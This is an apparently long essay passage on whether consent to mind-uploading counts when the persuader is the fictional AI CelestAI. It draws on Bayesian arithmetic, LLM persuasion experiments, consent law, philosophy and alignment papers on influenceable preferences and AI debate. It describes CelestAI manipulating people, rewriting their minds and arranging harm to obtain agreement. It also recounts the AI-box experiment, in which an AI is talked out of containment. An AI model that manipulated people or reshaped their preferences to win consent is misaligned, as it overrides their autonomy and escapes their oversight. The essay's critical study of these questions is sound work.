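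CelestAI gets a yes from 99% of the people for whom uploading is good and from 97% of those for whom it is bad. Out of 100 people of each kind, 99 and 97 agree, so

P(good | yes) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97) = 0.505.

Her brother was at 50% before he heard and is at 50.5% now.

If Nora had refused, he would have learned much more. Only one person in the first hundred says no to CelestAI, and three in the second, so a refusal lowers the probability that uploading is good to 25%, close to the 20% that follows from a refusal to the doctor. Yet CelestAI acts at once on a yes, the less informative answer, and takes a no as a reason to ask again.

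A yes to CelestAI isn't evidence that uploading is bad for the person who agrees. If a dying woman has a 90% chance of being better off in the computer, the chance is still about 90% after she says yes. Uploading is probably good for her because she is dying, which her family knew before she answered.

A high success rate doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If uploading suited 98% of people, a perfectly honest adviser would win over 98% of them, and someone who saw only the total could not tell that adviser from CelestAI. A yes to CelestAI is weak evidence because 97% of the people for whom uploading is bad also agree. A yes to a much weaker persuader can be just as uninformative. If a persuader wins over 48% of people whether or not uploading is good for them, a yes leaves the probability that uploading is good for Nora's brother at exactly 50%. But CelestAI's success rate leaves almost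 no room for a yes to prove more. Even if everyone who would benefit said yes, a persuader that won over 97% of the others could raise even odds only to 100/197, just under 51%.

CelestAI could make a yes count as evidence that uploading is good for someone by approaching only people who would benefit. But that evidence would come from CelestAI's decision to approach them, so Nora's brother would be relying on the machine's opinion of what is good for her, which the consent rule was meant to avoid.

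### Evidence and authority

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for letting adults run their own lives. One is that even ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else. The other is that a person's own way of living is best for them because it is their own, even if it is not the best in itself.

If consent matters because people know best what is good for them, it is evidence about their interests, but if it matters because their lives are theirs to run, it is an exercise of authority and can permit an act that is bad for them. For example, a woman may give a kidney to a brother who has never been kind to her. Her surgeon may think she will regret it and still operate, because her consent permits the operation whether or not it is good for her.

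The calculation shows that Nora's brother can't infer much about her welfare from her yes, but the decision could still have been hers. A lifeguard who shouts that there is a shark in the bay will get nearly every swimmer out of the water, and nobody would say he had taken away their right to decide.

Drink, threats and tricks undermine consent as authority, for the reasons given earlier. When the persuader is very able, another possible problem is that Nora's answer hardly depends on her. One test is whether CelestAI could have got her to refuse, had it wanted to, by telling her only true things. The lifeguard could not have kept the swimmers in the water without lying, because they wanted to live and there was a shark. If CelestAI could have sent Nora home just as easily, happy with her decision to stay human, then its goal determined her answer, and her character affected only what it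 had to say to persuade her.

This test needs some care with people who have no strong preference. A friend could probably talk Nora into either of two similar flats, and the one she rents would still be her choice, because she has little preference for the friend to override. It is more worrying if CelestAI can reverse her on something she has cared about all her life, such as whether to leave her father. People who are torn about uploading fall somewhere between these cases. Something has to tip them, and a neighbour's passing remark might do it, but CelestAI would pick its remark from thousands because it would tip them.

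The English Court of Appeal dealt with a human version of this problem in 1992, in the case of a young woman who had refused a blood transfusion after time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The judges said that a competent adult may refuse treatment for a good reason, a bad one or none at all. Yet they held that the doctors could lawfully give her blood, partly because she was very ill and partly because they thought her mother's influence had replaced her own decision. Lord Donaldson advised doctors in such cases to consider how strong-willed the patient is at the time, since pain, tiredness and drugs all weaken resistance. He also advised them to consider how the persuader is related to the patient, because parents, spouses and religious advisers can overbear someone with arguments that a stranger could not.

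Anyone who has played the game for a year knows CelestAI, so an onlooker should want some further sign that a player's decision was their own. Knowing CelestAI doesn't prove that it overrode a particular player's will. Most patients with devout mothers, after all, still make up their own minds.

### How persuasive real systems are

So far I have assumed that a persuader like CelestAI is possible. Experiments on real AI systems can partly test this, because researchers usually choose which side the system argues. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, assigned positions at random to both human and AI persuaders, so the humans argued against their own first answer on 48% of trials. How far a persuader moves people toward an assigned position roughly measures its control over them.

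If CelestAI's main advantage is that it knows its listeners, giving a real system personal information should make it more persuasive. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people debated either another person or GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, over several short rounds. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age and politics. In the version published in 2025, with 900 participants, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were about 81% higher, which doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% of them. Without the details, GPT-4's lead was small enough to be due to chance.

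A far larger experiment found much less benefit from personal information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 AI models. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers tested three ways of using personal information, including giving the model each participant's own explanation of their views. Using personal information added an average of 0.43 points to the change in agreement, and no method added more than one point.

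*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research on personalisation as conflicting, since one earlier experiment found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. All these experiments gave a model a handful of facts about a stranger, such as how they vote, and they show that this helps little, or perhaps moderately. The disagreement matters less for CelestAI than it might seem, because CelestAI has watched David play for months.

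In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to concentrate on information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as they could. But some of the models became less accurate. The share of accurate claims made by one version of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed to begin with, and that nearly 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

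The falsehoods were probably a by-product, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive. If that holds more widely, a rule against lying would make a persuader like CelestAI only slightly less effective.

The same experiment tested a small-scale version of CelestAI's method. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading system wrote at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. The system chose only between replies that followed the same strategy, whereas CelestAI chooses between whole conversations. Because of this limit, the researchers expect that better versions could do more.

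### Against the best human persuaders

A persuader can be better than any human and still fail most of the time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The best could win £1,000. Listeners weren't told who or what they were talking to.

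The AI systems beat every group, leading the tournament's top performers by 5.6 points, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for AI. The debaters got about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but it made no significant difference.

Speed seems to explain most of this. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasion also rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with whether listeners felt it had made things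 up.

Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The example of the doctor's patients can show how rates like these would affect what a yes proves. Suppose a persuader talks to every patient who said no, and changes the same share of minds whether uploading is good or bad for them.

| Share of refusers persuaded | Say yes if uploading is good | Say yes if it is bad | Chance that uploading is good, given a yes |
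|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 24% (lowest human group) | 84.8% | 39.2% | 68.4% |
| 34% (highest human group) | 86.8% | 47.2% | 64.8% |
| 48% (AI) | 89.6% | 58.4% | 60.5% |
| 97% (a persuader like CelestAI) | 99.4% | 97.6% | 50.5% |

These figures are only illustrative because the rates come from arguments about British policy and some opponents would have changed sides anyway. The assumption that good and bad advice work equally well is also a guess, though accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive in the experiment. On these numbers, the amount by which a yes improves even odds would shrink by almost two-thirds if the persuader were present-day AI. It would already shrink considerably with the expert humans.

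### From a petition to a body

People's opinions are easier to change than their lives, so it matters whether AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. In the contest with canvassers, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

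These actions took very little effort, and the AI models and methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A persuader that gets willing people to act is less troubling than one that wins over the unwilling. If CelestAI only did the former, it would upload the terminally ill and the lonely, but not Greg.

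Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the matter, because it would mean randomly assigning people to be talked into something permanent. The effect could be weaker than in the experiments above, because people usually know more about their own lives than about government policy, have thought about them for longer, and can ask their families. It could also be stronger, because participants in these studies met the persuader for a few minutes, by text, and mostly talked about subjects it had no power to affect, while CelestAI can spend years as someone's closest companion.

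One real episode suggests that long acquaintance may matter. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chatbot in August 2025, many users protested at losing what they regarded as a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Nobody has shown that the model set out to win their loyalty, but people's capacity for such attachment would not have shown up in a nine-minute argument about policy.

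Even if an AI's persuasion fades, that is little reassurance when the choice is permanent. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their listeners again five to ten months after the conversations in the contest between AI and experts. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. That matters to a campaigner who needs votes months later, but CelestAI needs people to stay convinced only until they are in the chair. If persuasion to upload faded at the same rate, most of the effect would be gone within a year, but by then the person would have uploaded and could not go back.

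### Iceman's comparison

In 2023 Iceman wrote that real AI systems looked nothing like CelestAI, and in terms of how they work, this was still largely true in 2026. CelestAI has one purpose, which it pursues in every conversation. The systems in the persuasion experiments argued whichever side the researchers assigned, and would have argued the opposite side to the next person if told to. CelestAI persuades people by understanding each of them, while the measured advantage of real systems came mostly from producing many claims quickly.

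Judged by results, real AI has moved closer to the fictional persuader. In 2023 researchers had good evidence that AI could write messages about as persuasive as a human's. Three years later it was beating world-champion debaters on subjects the debaters had chosen and prepared. The last of those contests ended in May 2026, and developers have released more capable models since.

That doesn't make a 97% success rate easy to reach. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. Changes in the later stages of training made more difference, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. There may also be a limit to how far any argument can move people. Nobody knows where that limit is, and testing systems that only supply facts to strangers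 is not a good way to find it.

CelestAI's success rate depends on people's circumstances as well as on what it says to them. TV Tropes suggests that almost anyone would agree once CelestAI could arrange events around them, and Greg holds out against everything it says until he is bleeding to death. A reader who doubts that words alone could persuade nearly everyone can therefore still take the story seriously, since a moderately persuasive system that controlled the electricity supply might do nearly as well.

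### Refusing to listen

If a conversation with CelestAI is such a poor guide, it may be better not to have one. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a similar case about clever arguments in 2013. He found each eccentric theory of ancient history he read convincing, and then found the rebuttals just as convincing. He concluded that in subjects where he couldn't tell good arguments from bad, being convinced by a theory was almost no evidence that it was true, so he was right to stay with the standard view. People who do this are allowing for a known weakness in their own judgement, though they can look closed-minded.

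The numbers from Nora's case show what listening is worth. Keep the scoring from her trial of Equestria (+1 for a good upload, −1 for a bad one, 0 for staying), and let *p* be the probability, before the conversation, that uploading is good for her. If she listens to CelestAI and does what she then feels like doing, her average result is

0.99*p* − 0.97(1 − *p*) = 1.96*p* − 0.97.

If she instead decides beforehand, she gets 0 for staying and 2*p* − 1 for uploading. Listening to the persuader beats both only when *p* is between about 49.5% and 75%, and it adds at most 0.01, when *p* is exactly 50%. Listening to the doctor would add 0.3 at the same *p*.

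So Nora may lose a great deal by refusing to upload, even though she loses almost nothing by refusing to listen. A dying woman whose *p* is 90% would lose 0.8 on this scale by always saying no. She would do better to decide to upload without ever letting CelestAI talk to her.

It is unclear where she would get the 90% from, because most of what anyone outside knows about life in the computer comes from CelestAI. But someone who ignores all of it may reject things that are true. Greg, for example, may well have dismissed a genuine conversation between his uploaded parents. According to TV Tropes, when CelestAI lets him watch them, he decides the conversation is fake because they happen to be talking about him.

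A compromise is to take the information in a less persuasive form. In the 2025 experiment, a conversation with an AI changed opinions between 41% and 52% more than a 200-word message from the same AI did. Nora could ask for CelestAI's case on paper, give it to a friend first, and read it after a night's sleep. A superintelligence would still write a very good letter, but it couldn't watch her reactions and adjust its argument as she read.

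Deciding in advance to say no is harder than refusing to listen, because she has to keep to the decision while CelestAI tries to change her mind. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this with volunteers who were sure that no AI could talk them into releasing it from a sealed computer. He played the AI in text conversations lasting at least two hours, and the first two volunteers both let him out. He later played three games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Five games with secret transcripts don't prove much, but the volunteers started with firmer intentions than most people have when they talk to a chatbot, and three of them still changed their minds against a human opponent.

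The holdouts in *Always Say No* resist better. CelestAI predicts that about 50,000 of the remaining 55,000 will still be outside at the end of the year. Some of the other 5,000 will have died, so it expects fewer than one in eleven to agree by then. These are the most stubborn people on Earth, since everyone easier to persuade has already uploaded. General Hugo Pelwicz, another survivor, held out himself, but CelestAI opened an upload centre in his bunker and talked his men into using it in front of him.

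The law offers little help to someone who is afraid of changing her mind. In England and Wales, an adult can refuse a treatment in advance, and doctors must respect the refusal if she later loses the capacity to decide. But she can withdraw it at any time while she still has capacity. This is normally sensible, because people learn things and their circumstances change, but it depends on the later decision being at least as much her own as the earlier one. If Nora resolved to stay after a month's thought at home and gave way after ten minutes with CelestAI, the decision to stay is more plausibly her own.

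A healthy person probably loses least by refusing for now. If a woman of thirty waits a year, she loses one year of an uploaded life that might last thousands, and she can still say yes next year, but once she uploads she can't return to her body. Waiting gives CelestAI more chances to catch her at a bad moment, so it works best if she also keeps away from the game.

She would want to make an exception in case she fell mortally ill, since she would then die if she refused. But if CelestAI knows about the exception, it has a reason to make her ill. Greg never said that he would upload to save his life, but CelestAI worked it out and let the bomb go off.

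## Deciding whether later approval counts

CelestAI can easily answer anyone who doubts the consent it obtains by telling them to ask the people who uploaded, nearly all of whom are glad they agreed. According to TV Tropes, Equestria keeps growing for hundreds of millions of years, and most of its residents never seem to get bored. If David thinks uploading was the best decision of his life, continuing to object to how CelestAI talked him into it can seem pedantic.

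### Lars's bad month

By the end of his first month as a pony, Lars wants CelestAI to change his brain so that he enjoys the life, a change he would have refused at the start. He complains that the month has been terrible and asks why CelestAI didn't arrange things so that he would decide he wanted to be modified. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it did arrange things that way.

His request satisfies Hanna's rule, because he asks aloud and by then he means it. It may also be sensible, since he has no body to go back to and can only spend millions of years as a miserable pony or a happy one. But that reasoning applies only to someone who is already a pony, so it doesn't show that he should have become one.

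Lars dislikes pony life at first, when his mind is still fairly close to that of the man who agreed to upload. He approves of it only after CelestAI has changed him, and he would then have approved whether or not it suited the original Lars, so his approval is not evidence that it did.

The bad review isn't reliable either. CelestAI designed Lars's surroundings, and it needed him to be unhappy enough to ask for the change. It had also altered him on arrival, as it does everyone, so that he could control a pony's body and find other ponies attractive. Neither review shows what an unaltered Lars would have thought of pony life after a fair trial.

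### Approving of the result and approving of the decision

Apart from its value as evidence, later approval might make the original consent valid. English law allows something like this. In 1873 a court held a man named Baxter to his purchase of houses and land at an auction. He had been too drunk to know what he was doing when he agreed to it, but he had confirmed the purchase once he was sober.

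Baxter's confirmation counted because he could have backed out instead, and because he sobered up without the seller's help. Lars can't back out, and CelestAI has been influencing the mind that now approves.

To count, later approval must also cover the persuader's methods, not only the result. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) imagines a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money and still think the parent was wrong to gamble. Lars could likewise love being a pony and still think CelestAI was wrong to get him drunk. If he said he was glad he had uploaded, that would not show what he thought of CelestAI's methods.

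### When gladness is good evidence

People often rely on how they expect to feel later, and they are often right to. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman gives an example in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema, expects to be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. Working is the right choice because of reasons such as a deadline, and her future gladness is only a sign of those reasons.

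Harman also lists circumstances in which gladness is an unreliable sign, and one is that it will come from love for someone. This fits David, because Butterscotch got a mind of her own only after he uploaded. He can hardly wish he had stayed human without wishing she had never got one, so he would probably be glad even if he had given up a happier life outside.

Howard takes a more alarming case from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family gratefully told French television viewers that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but it would not have justified what he did. Howard argues that the father considered only the future in which he broke the boy's legs, and should also have asked how his son would feel about the decision if he left them alone.

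The table applies this comparison to some familiar decisions and to Lars.

| Decision | People who went through with it | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery for a burst appendix | Glad | Sorry, if they survive |
| Learning to read | Glad | Often sorry |
| Recovering from an addiction | Mostly glad | Often wish they could stop |
| Breaking a boy's legs to make him a clown | Glad, in one case | Glad |
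| Uploading Lars | Glad, once altered | Probably glad, while life outside was comfortable |

In the first three rows, people on both sides favour the same choice. A recovering alcoholic's approval counts, even though recovery has changed what he wants, because many people who are still drinking want the same change and nobody has altered their minds to make them say so. In the last two rows, people are glad whichever choice was made, so their gladness can't help anyone choose. Howard thinks a hearing mother deciding whether to give her deaf baby a cochlear implant may be in this position. She can predict that her child will be glad of either choice, so she can't justify one of them by that prediction alone.

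Comparing the later views of people who upload with those of people who stay is harder to trust when one party controls both futures. CelestAI can make those who upload happy and let the town empty until those who stayed are sorry. Both groups would then favour uploading because of conditions CelestAI had produced.

Howard also discusses John Rawls's case of a psychiatrist considering a treatment that will make a patient abandon one philosophical belief for another. The patient will later approve of the treatment, but Rawls thought this irrelevant. It does seem circular to justify a treatment by an approval that exists only because of it. Howard thinks Rawls dismissed the approval too quickly, since every value has some cause and the patient may have good reasons for her new view. A woman whose parents made her learn the piano can explain what she hears in a sonata, and a sceptic can listen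 for it. If Lars could say only that being a pony feels wonderful, he would be describing an effect of the alteration without giving a reason to approve of it.

### Asking people who have already changed

So far the approval has come after the event. Nora needs to know beforehand how much weight to give the happy ponies she meets in the game.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people who have already made a transformative choice can't tell someone considering it what she most needs to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul calls an experience transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it and it also changes what the person cares about most. Her main real example is having a first child, and her most vivid example is becoming a vampire. People who have made such a choice can tell us what they think of it, but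 not whether it is good from the standpoint of our present selves, according to the page for her interview on the podcast Mindscape.

Bykvist (2015), reviewing Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, says she reaches the surprising conclusion that such choices are rational only if we value finding out what the new life is like, whether it turns out good or bad. By that standard, Nora could rationally upload out of curiosity, but few people would give up their bodies for that reason alone.

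Several philosophers think Paul asks for too much. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It seems rational to look. Rachel McKinnon points out that a trans person may not know what life after transition will be like but still know that going on as they are would be unbearable. A dying woman could reason about uploading in the same way, and prefer pony life to death without a detailed idea of what it would be like.

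In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rely on what mothers tell her. She discusses the objection that parents are misleading witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. Paul, replying to her own critics, argues that people should make such personal choices by their own values, which other people's reports can't supply.

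The mystery box is a good answer to Paul as long as it doesn't alter people's judgement. If the box rewired everyone who looked inside to love it, it would get equally good reviews. Parenthood lies between the two. It changes people, but some parents regret it, so the reviews vary with the facts. It would be a good sign if some ponies told Nora that they wished they had stayed human.

Even with complete information, Nora might not know which self's preferences to follow. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. Richard Pettigrew proposes instead that people give some weight to the preferences of each of their past, present and future selves. That is a reasonable compromise over an ordinary life. But if Nora lived 30 years as a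 human and a million as a pony, and gave every year equal weight, her human years would count for 0.003% of the total. She could give her present self more weight, but the theory doesn't specify how much.

### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people adjust to what they can get without noticing. He illustrated them with the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He thought it a mistake to judge a society by how well it satisfies such preferences, since people who have learned to want little are easy to satisfy.

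Elster suggested a way of telling adaptation from learning. Suppose a woman moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer it. If she moves back and soon prefers the country again, she was only adjusting to her surroundings. If she still prefers the city after moving back, she has probably learned something. This test can't be applied to people uploaded as ponies, because they can't go back.

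Donald Bruckner replied in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational. A dancer who injures her knee may come to love teaching, and it would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't really love it. Bruckner's test is whether people endorse their new preferences when they reflect on them. The test works for the dancer because her injury didn't affect her ability to reflect. It doesn't help much with Lars, since an AI that can change what he enjoys can also change what he thinks when he reflects on it.

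Elster made an exception for people who deliberately reshape their own desires. Lars asked to be altered, but his case fits the exception less well because CelestAI planned the request.

### Three ways of keeping score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the problem mathematically. In their model, a reward function represents a person's preferences by scoring whatever happens. Designers usually assume that this function stays fixed. If an AI can change it, designers have to decide which version to use for scoring.

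Suppose the original Lars scores a month of human life at 2 and a month as a pony at −5, while the altered Lars scores a month as a pony at 10. CelestAI is planning Lars's next two months. It can leave him human, upload him without altering his tastes, or upload him and alter his tastes at the end of the first month.

| What CelestAI does | Scored by his initial preferences | Scored by his final preferences | Scored by his preferences at the time |
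|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him human | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Uploads him unaltered | −5 − 5 = −10 | −5 − 5 = −10 | −5 − 5 = −10 |
| Uploads him, then alters him | −5 − 5 = −10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −5 + 10 = 5 |

An AI that follows his initial preferences will leave him human. One that follows his final preferences will upload and alter him, and will count the terrible month as a good one. One that follows his preferences at the time will also upload and alter him, but only by 5 points to 4. Once he has uploaded, the alteration is worth 30 points by his final preferences, 15 by his preferences at the time and nothing by his initial ones.

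Scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment creates a stronger incentive to change people the longer the plan runs, although it sounds the fairest of the three. Suppose Lars's first month were so bad that he scored it at −1,000. After that he gains 8 points a month compared with staying human, so he makes up the loss in under eleven years, and CelestAI is planning for millions. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple model that allows one irreversible change of preferences. If the changed person would score higher on average in the long run, a long enough plan will always include the change.

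Initial preferences have faults of their own. In one of the paper's examples, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he was about to question them himself. In another, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Some of the keenest players of Equestria Online may also want a life they would hate once they had it.

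The paper compares eight standards and finds that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under the most cautious, the AI may act only if every possible future version of the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction. This would stop CelestAI from uploading Lars, because his original self objects. It could also stop the upload of a dying woman, even if her present and future selves would both prefer it to death, because CelestAI could probably turn her into someone who longed to die, and that possible self's objection would count too. The more ways an AI has of changing people, the less it may do under this standard, unless someone decides which possible selves to ignore.

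Other philosophers have focused on how a person's values change. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who work towards a value they only partly grasp, like a student who takes a music class because she suspects there is more in the music than she can yet hear. Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that value changes are legitimate when people direct them themselves, and illegitimate when outside interference undermines their ability to do so.

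This explains why later approval of an education usually counts. A good school changes its pupils' values a great deal, but it also teaches them to argue, and some use that skill to reject what it taught. Lars's alteration did nothing to help him reconsider it. He could presumably ask CelestAI to reverse it, but he would first have to want it reversed.

### Minds made to agree

CelestAI can create new minds instead of changing existing ones. Most of the ponies in Equestria have never been human. In Lars's shard, mares outnumber stallions by nearly 100 to one. CelestAI designs these ponies to suit the shard's owner. They are happy with their lives and consent to whatever they do with the owner. According to Iceman, CelestAI values them as highly as humans.

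When CelestAI gave Butterscotch a mind, it also revised parts of her past, including the constant bullying from which David had rescued her. She loves him and presumably approves of having been made. Howard's comparison can't test her approval, because if CelestAI had never given her a mind, there would be nobody to ask. The same is true of human children, but parents can't choose their children's opinions. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that simply applying current human norms to digital minds would not always be appropriate. The rule that consent makes things permissible seems to need such care.

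In a LessWrong discussion, Roko (2024) suggested in *The ELYSIUM Proposal* that everyone be given a private utopia, run by an AI that represents their wishes. ThomasCederborg, another member, assumed that the AIs would perfectly obey two rules: every mind they create must enthusiastically consent to being created, and they may not torture it.

Cederborg then imagined Bob, who wishes nobody any harm but wants an ethical AI to build his utopia. By Bob's standards, an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. The AI can't do anything to Steve, so it builds OldSteve, a version of Steve as he might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve consents enthusiastically because he believes he has a moral duty to exist. His own thoughts then make him suffer terribly, but the AI has broken no rule because nobody is torturing him. It can make any number of copies. Steve would be horrified,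 since he regards OldSteve as a version of himself.

Roko answered that informed consent was probably the neatest boundary, perhaps with a check on how much of a mind's existence is miserable. Roko also mentioned Scott Alexander's idea that every child in such a world should learn about the other communities and how to leave. Cederborg replied that OldSteve doesn't lack any information.

The check for misery would flag OldSteve but not Butterscotch. Both consented, so only the check distinguishes their cases. When an AI can write the mind that answers, a consent rule protects nobody unless someone also judges whether that mind's life is good, and Hanna adopted her rule to avoid having to define a good life. Banning the creation of minds altogether would avoid the problem, but Roko pointed out that it would deny a good life to minds that would have enjoyed one.

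CelestAI kept Lars's memories and his taste for drink but replaced his opinion of being a pony, so CelestAI partly made his mind. His approval of being a pony counts about as much as Butterscotch's approval of her own creation.

### Utopia or horror

Readers disagree about whether the story describes a utopia or a horror, partly because they differ on whose approval counts. In Lars's shard, a vote on whether life there is good might go 101 to nil. A reader who counts those votes will see a utopia, but one who thinks CelestAI produced all 101 opinions will want to know what people thought before it influenced them, such as Lars's sober opinion that ponies were girly.

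TV Tropes records that some people needed to have it explained to them that the story was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. They may not have misunderstood it, since a reader who would like to be a pony already approves without any influence from CelestAI, and has less reason to discount the residents' happiness. One commenter on the first chapters of Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens* declared their values "well and truly satisfied", while another was frightened without knowing why. A third guessed from the cover picture that Síofra would come to regret her decision, which would at least have shown that CelestAI's residents are capable of regret.

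Some of the horror is unrelated to the residents' approval. CelestAI destroys intelligent aliens who don't fit its definition of "human", and however happy the ponies are, they can't approve on the aliens' behalf. Readers who believe uploading kills people don't accept the ponies' approval either, because they think the people who agreed to upload are dead.

Some readers react to CelestAI with both approval and horror. One poster on a forum for the Eldraeverse, another science-fiction setting, dismisses the worry about identity and treats CelestAI as an example of getting a godlike AI almost exactly right. But the poster is horrified that CelestAI makes minds in order to satisfy other minds.

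## Writing a stricter consent rule

The Eldraeverse poster adds that the benevolent AI in that setting would gladly satisfy someone's values through friendship and ponies, but with "rather tighter consent rules". The poster doesn't specify those rules, but Hanna would have to. CelestAI would obey the exact wording of whatever she wrote, so we can test a proposed rule by looking for what CelestAI could still do without breaking it.

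### Scripts, witnesses and waiting

The simplest ways to make the consent rule stricter come from hospitals. Hanna could have allowed CelestAI to discuss uploading only by reading out a fixed text that outsiders had written. David would then never have heard the theory about "alpha bad boys", and CelestAI could not have tailored its message to each listener.

But CelestAI could choose when to read the text, as Ruth chose the anniversary. It could also spend a year making Butterscotch the best part of David's day without mentioning uploading.

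An independent witness would have noticed that Lars was drunk and that Rachel was a child. Under Oregon's assisted-dying law, at least one of the two witnesses must not be a relative, an heir or an employee of the institution treating the patient. Hanna would need someone who gains nothing from the upload and doesn't rely on CelestAI. Such people become scarce, because a witness whose own children have uploaded may badly want to believe it was a good decision, and survivors who get their supplies through CelestAI, as Greg does, can't easily risk annoying it. CelestAI can also try to persuade the witness.

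A waiting period helps most when someone says yes in a bad moment. The determined woman who had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in each day had less than a 3% chance of refusing for ten years. If the rule required a second yes exactly 30 days after the first, she would have to give in on both days. The chance of that is one in a million for any given pair of days, so her chance of holding out for ten years rises to about 99.6%. This assumes her moods on the two days are unrelated. If CelestAI could make the thirtieth day so miserable that she had a one-in-ten chance of giving in, her chance of holding out for ten years would fall to about 69%.

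Waiting should also let the effects of persuasion wear off, as they mostly did within months in the contest between AI and human experts. But those listeners had no further conversations with the persuader, so CelestAI and every character it controls would have to stay silent during the wait.

Some people would die before a waiting period ended. In 2020 Oregon began to waive its fifteen-day waiting period for assisted dying for patients unlikely to live that long. A similar exception for uploading would give CelestAI a reason to make people ill, so it should cover only illnesses that CelestAI neither caused nor could cure.

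Hanna could also require a trial visit that leaves the body intact, much as Allocator let Charlie come back from his tour. The visitor should return home automatically and stay there for a month before deciding, because someone who has to ask to leave may never do so. A fair visit might have shown Lars how much he disliked being a pony. But CelestAI designs the visit, so it could give everyone a perfect month while letting problems such as frozen pipes build up at home. A month-long visit also can't show anyone what life there is like after a thousand years.

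### An advocate for the other side

Nora might do better with help from a machine. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game to help people judge answers too complicated to check directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

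Suppose CelestAI tells Lars he will love being a pony. An opposing advocate replies that he will love it only after a change to his brain. CelestAI answers that he will ask for the change himself, and the advocate says he will ask because CelestAI is going to give him a terrible month. Lars could never have worked this out alone, but now he has to check only the last point. He can ask CelestAI directly whether it is true, since CelestAI is not allowed to lie to him.

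Irving and colleagues support the idea with a comparison from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time can check the answer to any puzzle in the class NP if someone supplies a short proof. If both debaters play perfectly, a debate lets the same judge settle any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes working out who wins from a position in board games such as Hex. Each debater finds the best moves for its own side, so the judge only has to look at the one game that results instead of every possible game.

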